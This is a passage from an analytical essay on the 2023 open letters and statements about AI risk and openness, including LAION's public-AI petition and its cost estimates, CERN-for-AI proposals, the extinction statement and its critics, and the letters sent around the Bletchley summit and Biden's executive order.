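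The Decoder reported that LAION had hoped for 10,000 signatures. openPetition counted 3,627, about an eighth of the number FLI had reported by early May. According to the page's status line, the organiser did not submit the petition, but the timeline gives a submission date of 1 June 2023, four weeks before signing closed. That date alone is weak evidence that any of the five governments received it.

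Although the total was small, several supporters were well known. Hahn listed the AI pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber, the Stanford physicist Surya Ganguli and Thomas Wolf, a founder of Hugging Face. Stability AI's head of strategy, David Ha, also backed LAION, although his chief executive, Emad Mostaque, had signed FLI's letter.

Open Future, a group that campaigns for publicly funded digital infrastructure, warmly welcomed the proposal in *LAION petitions for a European public AI mission* (2023) as a broader alternative to the pause. It argued that governments were debating how far to restrict commercial AI, and that LAION had shown they could also build AI themselves. Open Future thought that elected institutions would ensure responsible use of the open models. Those institutions could decide what the centre trained and released, but they would have much less control over how people used a model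 afterwards.

LAION made a narrower case in a second appeal in 2023, while the European Parliament was working on its version of the AI Act. LAION's *An Open Letter to the European Parliament* warned that rules treating every foundation model (a large model that others adapt for many uses) as high-risk could make it impossible to develop open ones in Europe. It made three requests:

- The Act should distinguish between closed models sold as a service and open-source models, and exempt the latter from rules meant for the former where appropriate.
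- Rules for foundation models should be proportional to their actual risk, so that small or specialised models would not face the same requirements as the most dangerous ones.
- The EU should build large supercomputing facilities for AI research.

By open source, LAION meant the model, its data and its training code. It said it welcomed regulation. The letter did not specify a number of accelerators, and it suggested that researchers test the highest-risk systems in a closed environment with strong security. This position was more cautious than the petition's, and it attracted individuals and institutions, including ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, and the German AI Association, which has more than 400 member companies. Such companies stood to gain from lighter rules, which is a reason to check their claims about the burden of regulation. LAION did not estimate the cost of compliance.

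### The price of 100,000 accelerators

Schuhmann and colleagues did not estimate the cost of the centre in their petition. In April 2023 Schuhmann told Smith that an AI supercomputer would cost $1 billion to $5 billion. *Democratizing AI through community organizing*, a later, undated set of slides by Schuhmann, puts the cost at about $5 billion for 100,000 chips. By then he was asking the EU alone to pay, and he compared the computer to roads and water supply.

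*CERN for AI*, a 2024 report by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues for the think tank now called the Centre for Future Generations, gives a more detailed estimate for a later project. It puts the cost of 200,000 Nvidia GB200 "superchips" at about €65,000 each. Each superchip contains two accelerators, so one accelerator costs about €32,500, excluding networking and buildings.

| Estimate | What it covers | Accelerators | Total | Per accelerator |
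|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuhmann, low | Not itemised | 100,000 | $1 billion | $10,000 |
| Schuhmann, high | Not itemised | 100,000 | $5 billion | $50,000 |
| Juijn and colleagues | Chips only | 400,000 | €13 billion | €32,500 |
| Juijn and colleagues | Chips, network and buildings | 400,000 | €24.5 billion | €61,250 |
| Juijn and colleagues | All of the above, plus three years of staff, energy and operations | 400,000 | €31.5 billion | €78,750 |

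At these prices, LAION's 100,000 accelerators would cost about €3.3 billion for the chips alone, €6.1 billion with a network and buildings, and €7.9 billion including three years of operation. Schuhmann's $5 billion was therefore a reasonable, if slightly low, estimate for building the centre. His $1 billion would not have paid for the chips. The comparison is rough because the GB200 came out after the petition and is more powerful than anything LAION could have bought in 2023, and because staff costs would not shrink in exact proportion.

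The proposed number of chips went out of date faster than the estimated price. Juijn and colleagues reported that Elon Musk's xAI had started using a cluster of 100,000 in 2024. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, published in January 2025, reported that companies such as OpenAI were building clusters of more than 100,000 GB200s, or over 200,000 accelerators. It also noted that Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure that year, sixteen times Schuhmann's higher figure. If governments had agreed to the petition immediately and built the centre within a year, it would have matched the largest private clusters only briefly. To keep up, they would have had to keep buying new chips, and LAION did not discuss how to pay for them.

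### Europe's plans for a "CERN for AI"

Europe's existing public computers were much smaller. Juijn and colleagues counted about 32,000 AI chips, most of them older models, in all the machines of EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing programme. The European Commission had promised €800 million over three years for "AI Factories", which expand these machines for AI work. The Centre for Future Generations calculated that the €400 million spending limit for a single factory would pay for about 5,000 GB200s. That is a tenth of the accelerators LAION had asked for.

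The idea of a larger institution gained political support in 2024, when the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, proposed a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. Juijn and colleagues wanted the EU to spend €30 billion to €35 billion over three years on such an institution, with one main research site and up to five computing sites. They recommended that it pursue several neglected approaches to making AI trustworthy, because companies had more experience with the current methods and copied one another. They acknowledged that funding it would be hard. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, has about €95 billion for seven years, so they suggested joint borrowing or contributions from member states and companies.

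Their proposal also covers how to handle dangerous models, a question LAION left open. Most research would take place in a lower security tier open to outside researchers and companies. A higher tier would hold dangerous models and sensitive research, with enough protection to stop criminal gangs, disloyal employees and many state-backed hackers. Juijn and colleagues thought the open models of 2024 were probably safe. But they wanted governments to restrict open releases, and the institution to keep its own strongest models closed, if evidence showed that the next generation could help people design biological weapons.

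This is a better safety plan than LAION's because it states what would happen to a dangerous model. But it gives up LAION's main promise, since the public might not get the most capable models it had paid for. Outside researchers would then depend on the institution's staff for access, much as they now depend on companies. Public ownership would still give governments more say in what the institution studied and whom it admitted.

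In its later blueprint, the Centre for Future Generations reserved at least a quarter of the resources for basic research into reliability and how models work internally. It proposed starting with European countries and close research partners such as Britain and Canada. The think tank warned against defeatism over the size of American investments, citing the recent success of the Chinese company DeepSeek with comparatively few resources, but accepted that money and computing power still mattered.

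Chatham House, the London policy institute, was less certain that CERN was a good model. Particle physicists can study nature with a machine they own, but an AI safety centre would need information about the strongest commercial models, and companies might not share it. Some harms also appear only when people use a system in a hospital or an office, where a central laboratory cannot easily observe them. Chatham House still considered the idea credible as part of a wider system of regulation.

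In 2026 *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejected the idea from the AI-risk camp's point of view. It argued that the politically realistic version was another laboratory trying to catch up with the leaders, which would do little for safety. A joint project could help if governments also paused the companies and merged their work, but the post called this unlikely and favored a treaty with inspections. LAION had offered public computing in 2023 as a replacement for a pause, whereas the post argued that it would make people safer only if combined with one.

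Later plans give LAION little credit. Juijn and colleagues do not mention it. Chatham House names three other advocates, including the AI researcher Holger Hoos and Gary Marcus, who had signed FLI's letter. Reddel and Pataki wrote in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that earlier proposals had focused narrowly on science and academia, but LAION's petition also promised models to businesses and public services.

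Hoos and Morten Irgens, a co-founder of the European research network CLAIRE, both supported LAION's letter to the Parliament. CLAIRE's campaign page, *CERN for AI*, includes an interview with Schuhmann in its reading list. These links show that LAION belonged to the same circle as other supporters of the idea, but not that it persuaded the Commission or the California lawmakers who later planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

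## The one-sentence extinction statement and the replies to it

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*. In a single sentence of 22 words, the signatories declared that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", like tackling nuclear war, pandemics and other "societal-scale risks". FLI and LAION had both told governments what to do, but this statement made no specific request.

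More than 350 people had signed the statement by the day of its release, according to Roose's *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). They included the heads of three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had rejected FLI's proposed pause, according to KSL's *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts say in new warning*. But Microsoft's chief technology and science officers signed the new statement, as did two Google executives in charge of AI policy. Altman had complained that FLI's letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". In *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, Meyer (2023) remarked that the new 22-word statement added little nuance but dropped the call for a pause.

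Bengio, Russell and Mostaque signed both letters. Musk and Wozniak did not sign the new one, and neither did anyone from Meta. Signatories from outside technology included the former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid and the environmentalist Bill McKibben. McKibben told Meyer that the world had ignored climate warnings 35 years earlier and that he hoped it would act on one such problem in time.

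### Why the centre wrote so little

Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Roose that he wanted to unite experts who were worried about powerful AI but disagreed about how it might do harm and how to respond. He had avoided a long list of proposed measures because he thought such a list "dilutes the message". He told Meyer that the main point of a longer statement can get lost and that "people might object to small details", as FLI's critics had done.

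The centre also wanted more people to speak openly. Its introduction to the statement said that people could find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the centre wanted everyone to know how many experts shared that concern. Hendrycks described the letter as a "coming-out" for executives who had worried in private. The organisers wrote in their LessWrong announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, that they hoped to bring the subject "further into the overton window", the range of opinions people can hold in public without seeming extreme.

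In the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*, Hendrycks said that the main difficulty in collecting signatures was asking people in the right order. He estimated who would sign alone, who would want to see two or three friends on the list and who would want seven, and approached them in that order over about a month. He thought that emailing everybody at once "would have completely failed". Some people therefore signed partly because others had, so the list does not represent hundreds of independent judgements.

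The statement's minimal wording had drawbacks. Meyer suspected that executives liked a text that made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do with it. They did not have to change anything to sign. Hendrycks hoped that the statement would inspire "additional thought on policies", but signatories already had policies of their own, which critics could attack instead of the statement. Altman, for example, favoured government licences for makers of the largest models and an international agency like the one that oversees nuclear energy.

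Signatories also had different dangers in mind. David Krueger, a Cambridge computer scientist who helped promote the statement, said he was not "wedded to some particular kind of risk". Bruce Schneier, the security technologist, signed but soon had doubts. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, Schneier (2023) wrote that he expected people to see new security risks coming long before they arrived, and that he was more worried about AI and robots that act on the physical world. He ended by telling himself to "learn not to sign on to group statements".

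### Present harms outside the signed sentence

Critics of FLI had complained that it neglected harms people already suffered. The Center for AI Safety acknowledged such harms, but not in the sentence people signed. The statement's introduction refers to "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI". In the centre's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisers called it crucial to address the damage AI was already doing around the world, and Hendrycks named malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks. He added systemic bias in other remarks, and in KSL's report he said that society could manage the "urgent, ongoing harms" of AI products while starting to address possible catastrophes.

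Hendrycks clearly did not think extinction was the only urgent risk, but his remarks are weak evidence that critics changed the text. Although the introduction resembles what the AI ethics camp had asked for, the centre credited no critic and published no earlier draft. The signatories signed only the sentence about extinction, so they did not commit to doing anything about bias or misinformation.

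The evidence is better that the centre left out policy demands to avoid objections, because Hendrycks said it did. He did not say whose objections he meant. The openness camp and the laboratories whose leaders he wanted to sign had both opposed a pause, and the laboratories are the more likely reason the statement did not call for one.

### The dispute over urgency

Bender replied at once. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Goudarzi (2023) quoted her charge that "AI bros" were pointing at a monster to distract people from data theft, energy use and bias. Goudarzi asked why companies kept releasing and improving a technology they feared so much, and suggested it might be time to "put the brakes on".

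Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) made a more careful argument the same day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, objecting that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. If the signatories thought that existing AI systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone, they wrote, the executives among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. But the three suspected that most signatories thought runaway AI was some way off and would require an unpredictable scientific advance, in which case more urgent harms should come first.

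This leaves out dangers that are years away but take years to prepare for. Hendrycks had that kind of danger in mind when he compared the signatories to nuclear scientists who urged caution in the 1930s, before anyone had built a bomb. He said nobody was claiming GPT-4 could cause a catastrophe. The assumption that runaway AI needs an unforeseeable breakthrough has also become less reliable as AI systems have improved.

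Lazar and his co-authors argued more convincingly that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do the feared damage much earlier than a rogue AI could, and that the rules AI executives had proposed would "further cement their power". They wanted to keep extreme risks as part of a wider discussion. They also asked whether a democratic majority anywhere wanted companies to build godlike AI, a question that many in the AI-risk camp would welcome.

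### FAccT's call to use existing tools

In June the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) published its own statement. Bender and colleagues had presented "Stochastic Parrots" there two years earlier. VentureBeat reported more than 150 signatories while the conference was meeting in Chicago, and the list later passed 250.

The text is five sentences long. The signatories welcomed calls to develop AI in ways that protect the public interest and fundamental rights. They wrote that their research had long anticipated harms, including biased algorithms that deny people life-saving health care and language models that worsen manipulation and misinformation. It had also shown how people can build AI systems, check them or oppose them in defence of human rights, democracy and social justice. They wrote that the tools already existed and that policymakers should "fully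 deploy them".

The conference's five-member executive committee, which included Lazar, signed first. Gebru, Kapoor, Narayanan and Myers West signed too, along with Alondra Nelson and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had both advised the White House on AI policy. Several people from the other side of the argument also signed: Krueger, Haydn Belfield of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who had signed the extinction statement. Baeza-Yates had signed FLI's letter.

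They could all sign because the committee did not mention extinction and referred to AI systems "of all levels of complexity and capability". Like Hendrycks, the committee attracted a wider range of signatories by leaving things out. It named no law, regulator or deadline, so a legislator who wanted to follow its advice would have had to ask the signatories which tools they meant. That August, Alan Chan, another FAccT signatory, argued in the Time essay *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) for dealing with present harms and extinction together.

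### Nature's editorial and the burden of proof

Nature's editors were less conciliatory in an unsigned editorial published in late June, headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Nature on AGI risk* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the editorial's main demand, that consultations such as the forthcoming British summit on AI safety should include researchers who study AI's harms and people from communities at risk. The post calls the demand lame and complains that the editors dismissed the risk "pretty summarily, without engagement".

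In a fuller rebuttal, *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) quotes the editors' claims that "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk are not constructive and that the spectre of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Lazar and colleagues had feared instead that the companies would get the regulation they wanted. Neither prediction fits SB 1047 well, because concern about catastrophe produced that bill a year later and large AI companies fought it.

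Price's own argument, drawn from risk management, is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals on its booster rockets fail, managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's managers were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100.

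Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a crude upper limit for a danger to the whole species. With eight billion people, even a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction means 800 expected deaths. Price concludes that people who want to set the risk aside need to be extremely confident, and that Nature's editors could not have had the expertise to be that confident.

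A sceptic could object that this rule lets anyone stop any project by imagining a large enough disaster. Price answers that leading scientists are raising this concern and that the probabilities they give are far from tiny. This is a good reason not to dismiss the risk, although the probabilities are still expert guesses. It does not settle how a government should divide its budget between preventing extinction and reducing discrimination. It also does not undermine the editors' demand about who should attend summits, because Price wants the people who study short-term and long-term risks to work together.

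### BCS and the case for less alarm

BCS, the British professional body also called the Chartered Institute for IT, objected to the alarm itself. It started collecting signatures on 7 June and published an open letter in July with more than 1,370 names. The BBC's *More than 1,300 experts call AI a force for good* reported that BCS organised the letter to counter "AI doom". Signatories included Anne-Marie Imafidon, who runs the education charity Stemettes, and the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi.

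BCS's three-sentence letter, *The future of AI*, begins, "AI is not an existential threat to humanity", and predicts that AI will be "a transformative force for good" if people make the right decisions about its development and use. It proposes that Britain lead in setting professional and technical standards, with a code of conduct, international collaboration and "fully resourced regulation". It says "Coded in Britain" would then become a byword for ethical, inclusive AI.

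BCS offered no evidence for its opening claim. Its chief executive, Rashik Parmar, dismissed "evil robot overlords" and the film The Terminator, but this does not answer an argument from Hinton or Bengio. He also wanted licensed professionals to create and manage AI, which could benefit a professional body like BCS. BCS did want governments to regulate how people use AI, though not the technology itself. It opposed a pause because some countries and bad actors would ignore one.

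These replies took different positions. BCS denied that AI threatened humanity's existence, the FAccT committee did not discuss that threat, and Lazar and colleagues accepted that the probability of extinction might have risen. FAccT's signatories wanted governments to act on harms the signatories had documented for years, while BCS wanted the public to feel more confident about AI. A government could satisfy BCS with a code of conduct and a promotional campaign without giving any remedy to a patient denied treatment by a biased algorithm.

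### Do warnings of extinction crowd out present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of extinction make people care less about present harms. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people and registered their hypotheses in advance. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice, and the samples were balanced for ideology and gender.

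In each experiment, one group read five headlines with short introductions, all about existential risks. A second group read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the style consistent, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to sound like the New York Times. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how large the impact would be.

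The table gives the estimated effects of the existential-risk headlines. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
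| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
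| Likelihood of immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing catastrophe. Only one result suggests that they also distracted people from immediate harms. In May, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger experiment in June did not replicate it. The unadjusted p-value for June was 0.45, which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4. A small fall is still possible, but one as large as in May is unlikely.

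In the June experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of both kinds of harm about equally. This is good evidence against the claim that a few alarming headlines make people forget about bias or misinformation.

The experiment is weaker evidence about months of coverage, because participants read five headlines once and answered soon afterwards. The rating scale also allowed them to report high concern about every risk, whereas the distraction charge is about limited attention. Hoes was suitably modest in a University of Zurich news release, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

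### Legislators and funders

Hoes and Gilardi measured public concern, but legislators can hold only so many hearings and funders have limited budgets, so either could neglect present harms even if voters remained worried about them. There is less evidence about legislators, and it is mixed.

Catastrophic risk did reach the agenda of US senators, who held a forum called "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios" on 6 December 2023. Janet Haven, a FAccT signatory and head of Data & Society, a research institute that studies AI's social effects, was one of the speakers. *Written Statement of Janet Haven* (Haven, 2023) describes work on fairness and human dignity, so the senators also heard from someone in the AI ethics camp. The forum may still have taken time from other subjects, but one forum is not enough evidence to tell.

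According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee in Britain found apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The committee listed cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation as near-term security risks. It thought catastrophe less likely but did not rule it out.

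International summits followed a similar course. Brookings, a Washington think tank, noted that governments focused on AI safety at the 2023 and 2024 meetings but moved away from existential risk at the Paris summit in 2025. It welcomed the change because it wanted policymakers to spend most of their time on more urgent risks. If warnings of extinction did crowd other subjects out of these summits, they did not do so for long. But governments that stop discussing extinction may not spend that time on discrimination or labour exploitation.

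The claim about funders is the hardest to assess. Kapoor and Narayanan had written in March 2023 that long-term worries were drawing resources away from pressing ones. To test this, researchers would have to compare grants for work on long-term and present risks before and after the 2023 letters. They would also have to trace where new money for AI safety came from, since a donor worried about extinction might otherwise have paid for pandemic prevention rather than research on biased algorithms. Neither the FAccT committee nor Lazar and colleagues offered such figures, so their replies do not prove the claim.

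## The Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness, October 2023

Governments began to act on the year's warnings about AI in the autumn of 2023. President Joe Biden signed an executive order on 30 October, and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, opened an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park two days later. Three groups of critics published letters that week. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, collected signatures for a statement defending openness. Unions and human rights groups complained to Sunak that his summit had shut out the people AI affects most, and a group of investors and founders warned Biden against restricting open-source AI.

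### Pressure to restrict open models

Some politicians had worried about open models since early that year, when Meta's first LLaMA model, which the company had offered only to approved researchers, leaked. US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta about possible fraud, malware and harassment, and criticised the "unrestrained and permissive manner" of the release, VentureBeat reported. In July Meta openly released a successor, Llama 2. By October the Commerce Department was considering a blockade on "a broad category of general-purpose AI programs", according to an Atlantic report quoted in a footnote to the Open Source Initiative's *Civil Society Letter on Openness for NTIA Process* (2024).

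In September 2023, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute, published the most detailed case for limits on open-sourcing. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) accepted that open-sourcing had brought large net benefits so far, and thought existing models arguably could not yet cause the most extreme harm. But they expected that some models would soon be too dangerous to publish, "at least initially", because criminals might use them to build biological weapons or attack essential services.

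Defenders of openness often point to ordinary software, where publishing the code helps people to find and repair flaws. Seger and colleagues gave four reasons why they expected advanced AI to favour attackers instead:

- Someone with a copy of the model can disable its safeguards and may be able to train it to do new dangerous things.
- Attackers with a copy can find weaknesses that they could not easily have discovered otherwise.
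- Researchers need a lot of time and money to study a model's flaws, and often have no simple way to fix them.
- Developers cannot make sure that everyone who has built a product on the model installs the fix.

The paper recommended that developers release models in stages and give researchers and auditors special access to those they did not publish. It also recommended that governments use liability, licences or fines to make developers do this if they would not do it voluntarily. The paper had 22 authors, who did not all endorse every claim. They thanked Stella Biderman of EleutherAI for comments, and a month later she was one of the first to sign Mozilla's statement.

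### The case for openness

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* is under 400 words long. The signatories called for "openness, transparency, and broad access" to reduce current and future harms, and wrote that this "needs to be a global priority". Five months earlier, the Center for AI Safety had used the same phrase, "global priority", about preventing extinction. Mozilla's "society-scale harm" also resembles the Center's "societal-scale risks". The drafters may have intended a reply, but the similar wording does not prove it.

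The signatories conceded that malicious people can abuse open models and that ill-equipped developers can deploy them, but replied that the same is true of proprietary technology and that public access and scrutiny have repeatedly made technology safer. People do abuse closed models, but the signatories did not compare how much harm each kind of model allows, or what its developer can do once the abuse begins. They also assumed, without explaining why, that AI would follow the history of other technologies, which was the point Seger and colleagues disputed.

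They also called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that only tight, proprietary control of foundational models could protect society. Their more careful opponents, such as Seger and colleagues, did not think that. They wanted developers to keep only certain highly capable models private, while still letting outsiders study them.

The signatories warned that governments could concentrate power and hurt competition by rushing into "the wrong kind of regulation", but did not say what kind that was. A week later, Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023), by Mark Surman of Mozilla and another signatory, opposed licences for large language models. It quoted Kapoor and Narayanan, who thought licensing would "increase concentration and may worsen AI risks". Google and Amazon had already invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. If only companies with such backers could afford a licence,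 the law would protect them from competitors. A rule for only the few most capable models would burden small developers less, since hardly any of them could pay to train one, but it might still leave them with weaker models to build on.

The statement names three uses of openness:

1. Independent researchers can learn about AI's capabilities and harms faster, and share what they find.
2. Regulators can adopt tools to monitor large AI systems, which increases public scrutiny and accountability.
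3. New developers who want to build responsible AI can enter the field more easily.

New developers have the clearest need for published weights, because a start-up that rents access to another company's model depends on that company's prices and terms. Researchers could do some of their work with the special access that Seger and colleagues proposed, though the developer would then choose who gets it. Regulators need public weights least, because a legislature can give them the power to inspect a closed model.

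As one example of openness improving safety, Surman and his co-author wrote that open source had already helped to catch critical bugs in the tools people use to develop AI. Those bugs were in program code, which a skilled person can read. Nobody can read a model's weights that way, so the example is weak evidence that publishing weights would reveal a dangerous ability. However, researchers who have the weights can run experiments that a company's paying customers cannot.

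### No definition of "open" and no limit on release

The Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness did not define "open". It acknowledged a debate about what the word means for AI, but said the debate should speed people up rather than slow them down. It endorsed a "spectrum of approaches" from open source to open science. Stanford University academics Ho and Liang (2024) noted that the openness of a foundation model depends on the availability of its weights, documentation, data and computing power as well as its source code.

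Supporters of opposite policies could quote the joint statement. A government could require every company to publish its training data but keep its weights private, which would provide much of the disclosure that Gebru, Bender and their co-authors had demanded in March. Or a company could publish its weights and keep its training data secret, as Meta did with Llama.

The drafters also did not explain when a developer should keep a model private. The signatories acknowledged that they had "different views on how open source AI should be managed and released". The statement gives no guidance to a developer who finds that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Surman and his co-author later mentioned "responsible release" without describing it.

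Seger and colleagues gave more guidance, though they did not draw a precise line either. They wanted developers to assess, before release, what a model could do both in its original form and after others had modified it. They left it to developers, standards bodies and open-source communities to agree on which parts of a model to release and when. Their definition of a highly capable model, one that performs well across a broad range of cognitive tasks and often matches or beats a human, would also have been too vague to use in a law.

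### Meta, Mistral and the ethics researchers

Yann LeCun of Meta and about 70 others supported the statement at its launch, according to the newsletter DistilINFO. More than 1,500 people had signed within about a week, and Mozilla's count later reached 1,821. That was about half the number who signed LAION's petition, but Mozilla's list included people who had been on opposite sides of the AI debate that year.

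Mozilla displays the first 82 signatories below the text. They include people from several groups that stood to gain from openness in different ways. The table's last column is an inference from their work, because the statement does not give individual signatories' reasons.

| Group | Some of the signatories | What they could gain |
|---|---|---|
| AI ethics and digital rights | Deborah Raji, Abeba Birhane, Joy Buolamwini, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute | Models they can audit without a company's permission |
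| Companies that publish models | LeCun and Joelle Pineau of Meta; Arthur Mensch, Cedric O and Charles Gorintin of Mistral | Freedom to continue publishing |
| Investors | Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz, Andrew Ng of AI Fund | Cheaper models for the start-ups they finance |
| Open research and software groups | Biderman of EleutherAI, Jenia Jitsev of LAION, Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative | Models and data to study and build on |
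| Governments | Jean-Noël Barrot of France, Audrey Tang of Taiwan | Less dependence on a few foreign companies |

Eight of the 82 listed Mozilla as an affiliation. Mozilla had its own open-source AI company, Mozilla.ai. None listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Microsoft as an employer.

Surman and his co-author were pleased that some signatories came from "surprising places" and were working with people they usually disagreed with. They disagreed about, among other things, whether to regulate AI models at all. In mid-November, Ng (2023) wrote that governments should regulate applications rather than the underlying technology, and should not pass rules that stifle open-source development. He approved of France and Germany's objections to parts of the EU's AI Act that would have burdened companies building foundation models. The AI Now Institute had been calling for more regulation and enforcement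 since March. A legislator deciding how to vote on a foundation model bill could therefore have learned very little from seeing both Ng's and Kak's names on the statement.

The signatories also disagreed about catastrophe. In 2024, LeCun complained that some people who wanted limits on open-source AI "invoke the fantasy of existential risk" (Fortune, 2024). Bruce Schneier had signed the extinction statement and afterwards told himself to stop signing group statements, but he signed this one. *Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI*, a later Mozilla paper by Surman, Bdeir and colleagues, places Mozilla among "AI realists", who want to solve present harms and are cautiously optimistic about the technology. As an example of the unbridled optimism it rejects, the paper links to a manifesto on the website of Andreessen Horowitz, the firm where Midha worked.

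The Stochastic Parrots paper had four authors, and none of them is among the first 82 signatories, though they could be among the 1,739 people further down the list. They had reason to support the statement, since it favours transparency and criticises concentrated power. They also had reason to avoid it, since it does not mention the workers who filter training data or the artists whose work companies take. A company could publish a model's weights without paying either group.

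### The letter to Rishi Sunak

The other letter from the AI ethics side was about who gets to make decisions. Connected by Data, a British campaign group, organised it with the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the Open Rights Group. The organisers counted more than 100 signatories in a press release dated 30 October, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023). The signatories included Amnesty International, the American union federation AFL-CIO and union confederations with tens of millions of members.

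The full letter, which the TUC published, told Sunak that he had marginalised "the communities and workers most affected by AI". The signatories called the summit a "closed door event" that gave too much attention to remote existential risks, while the corporations building AI systems tried to shape the rules. They described people losing their jobs because of an algorithm, lenders profiling applicants by postcode, and police relying on discredited software to predict crime. They wanted affected communities to have an "equal seat at the table" at the summit and in the work that followed.

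The signatories gave no evidence that existential risks were remote, but their main demand did not depend on the risks being remote. Someone who expects a catastrophe can still want unions to help decide how employers use AI. Marcus, who had signed FLI's pause letter, also signed this one and called it a "landmark moment".

Mozilla, the AI Now Institute and the digital rights group Access Now signed the letter, and Surman, Kak and Access Now's Brett Solomon had signed the Joint Statement. The two texts are compatible but propose different remedies. The Joint Statement favored open models, which would give more people access to the technology, and the letter asked for access to policymakers. A worker dismissed by an algorithm would need to know why the employer made the decision and how to challenge it, and being able to download a language model would be of little help.

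At the summit, government representatives signed a statement supporting a public role in testing AI models. Sunak said that companies should not "mark their homework", the Press Herald reported. This partly answered the complaint about corporate influence, since officials would check some of the companies' claims, but it did not give unions or affected communities a say in what the officials tested. The organisers had released their letter only two days before the summit, which left Sunak little time to change the guest list.

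### The letter to Joe Biden

Andreessen Horowitz, a Silicon Valley investment firm, sent its letter within days of Biden's executive order. The signatories included Mensch, LeCun, Amjad Masad of the software company Replit, and Tobi Lütke of the e-commerce company Shopify, who had just written online that "AI regulation is a terrible idea". Mensch and LeCun also signed Mozilla's statement.

Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, said that making AI companies report to the government would probably make new technology harder and more expensive to develop, according to the Press Herald. He also feared for the open-source community, and argued in a statement to the US Senate that limits on open-source AI would damage academic research, because open tools let scholars analyse and adapt software without a company's restrictions. Kapoor and Narayanan, who had no stake in the firm's investments,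 had made a similar argument about academic access in March. Andreessen Horowitz also had a financial interest in open models, since start-ups save money by using a free model instead of paying OpenAI or Google.

The letter also contained a false claim. AI researchers often call models "black boxes" because nobody can fully explain how they reach their answers, and the signatories wrote that recent advances had "resolved this issue". Casado and another signatory, the programmer John Carmack, later admitted that this was untrue. The error matters because the firm used the claim to argue that open models are safe. If experts could read a model's reasoning from its weights, publishing the weights would let anyone check for hidden dangers, but in 2023 researchers could not read a model's reasoning this way.

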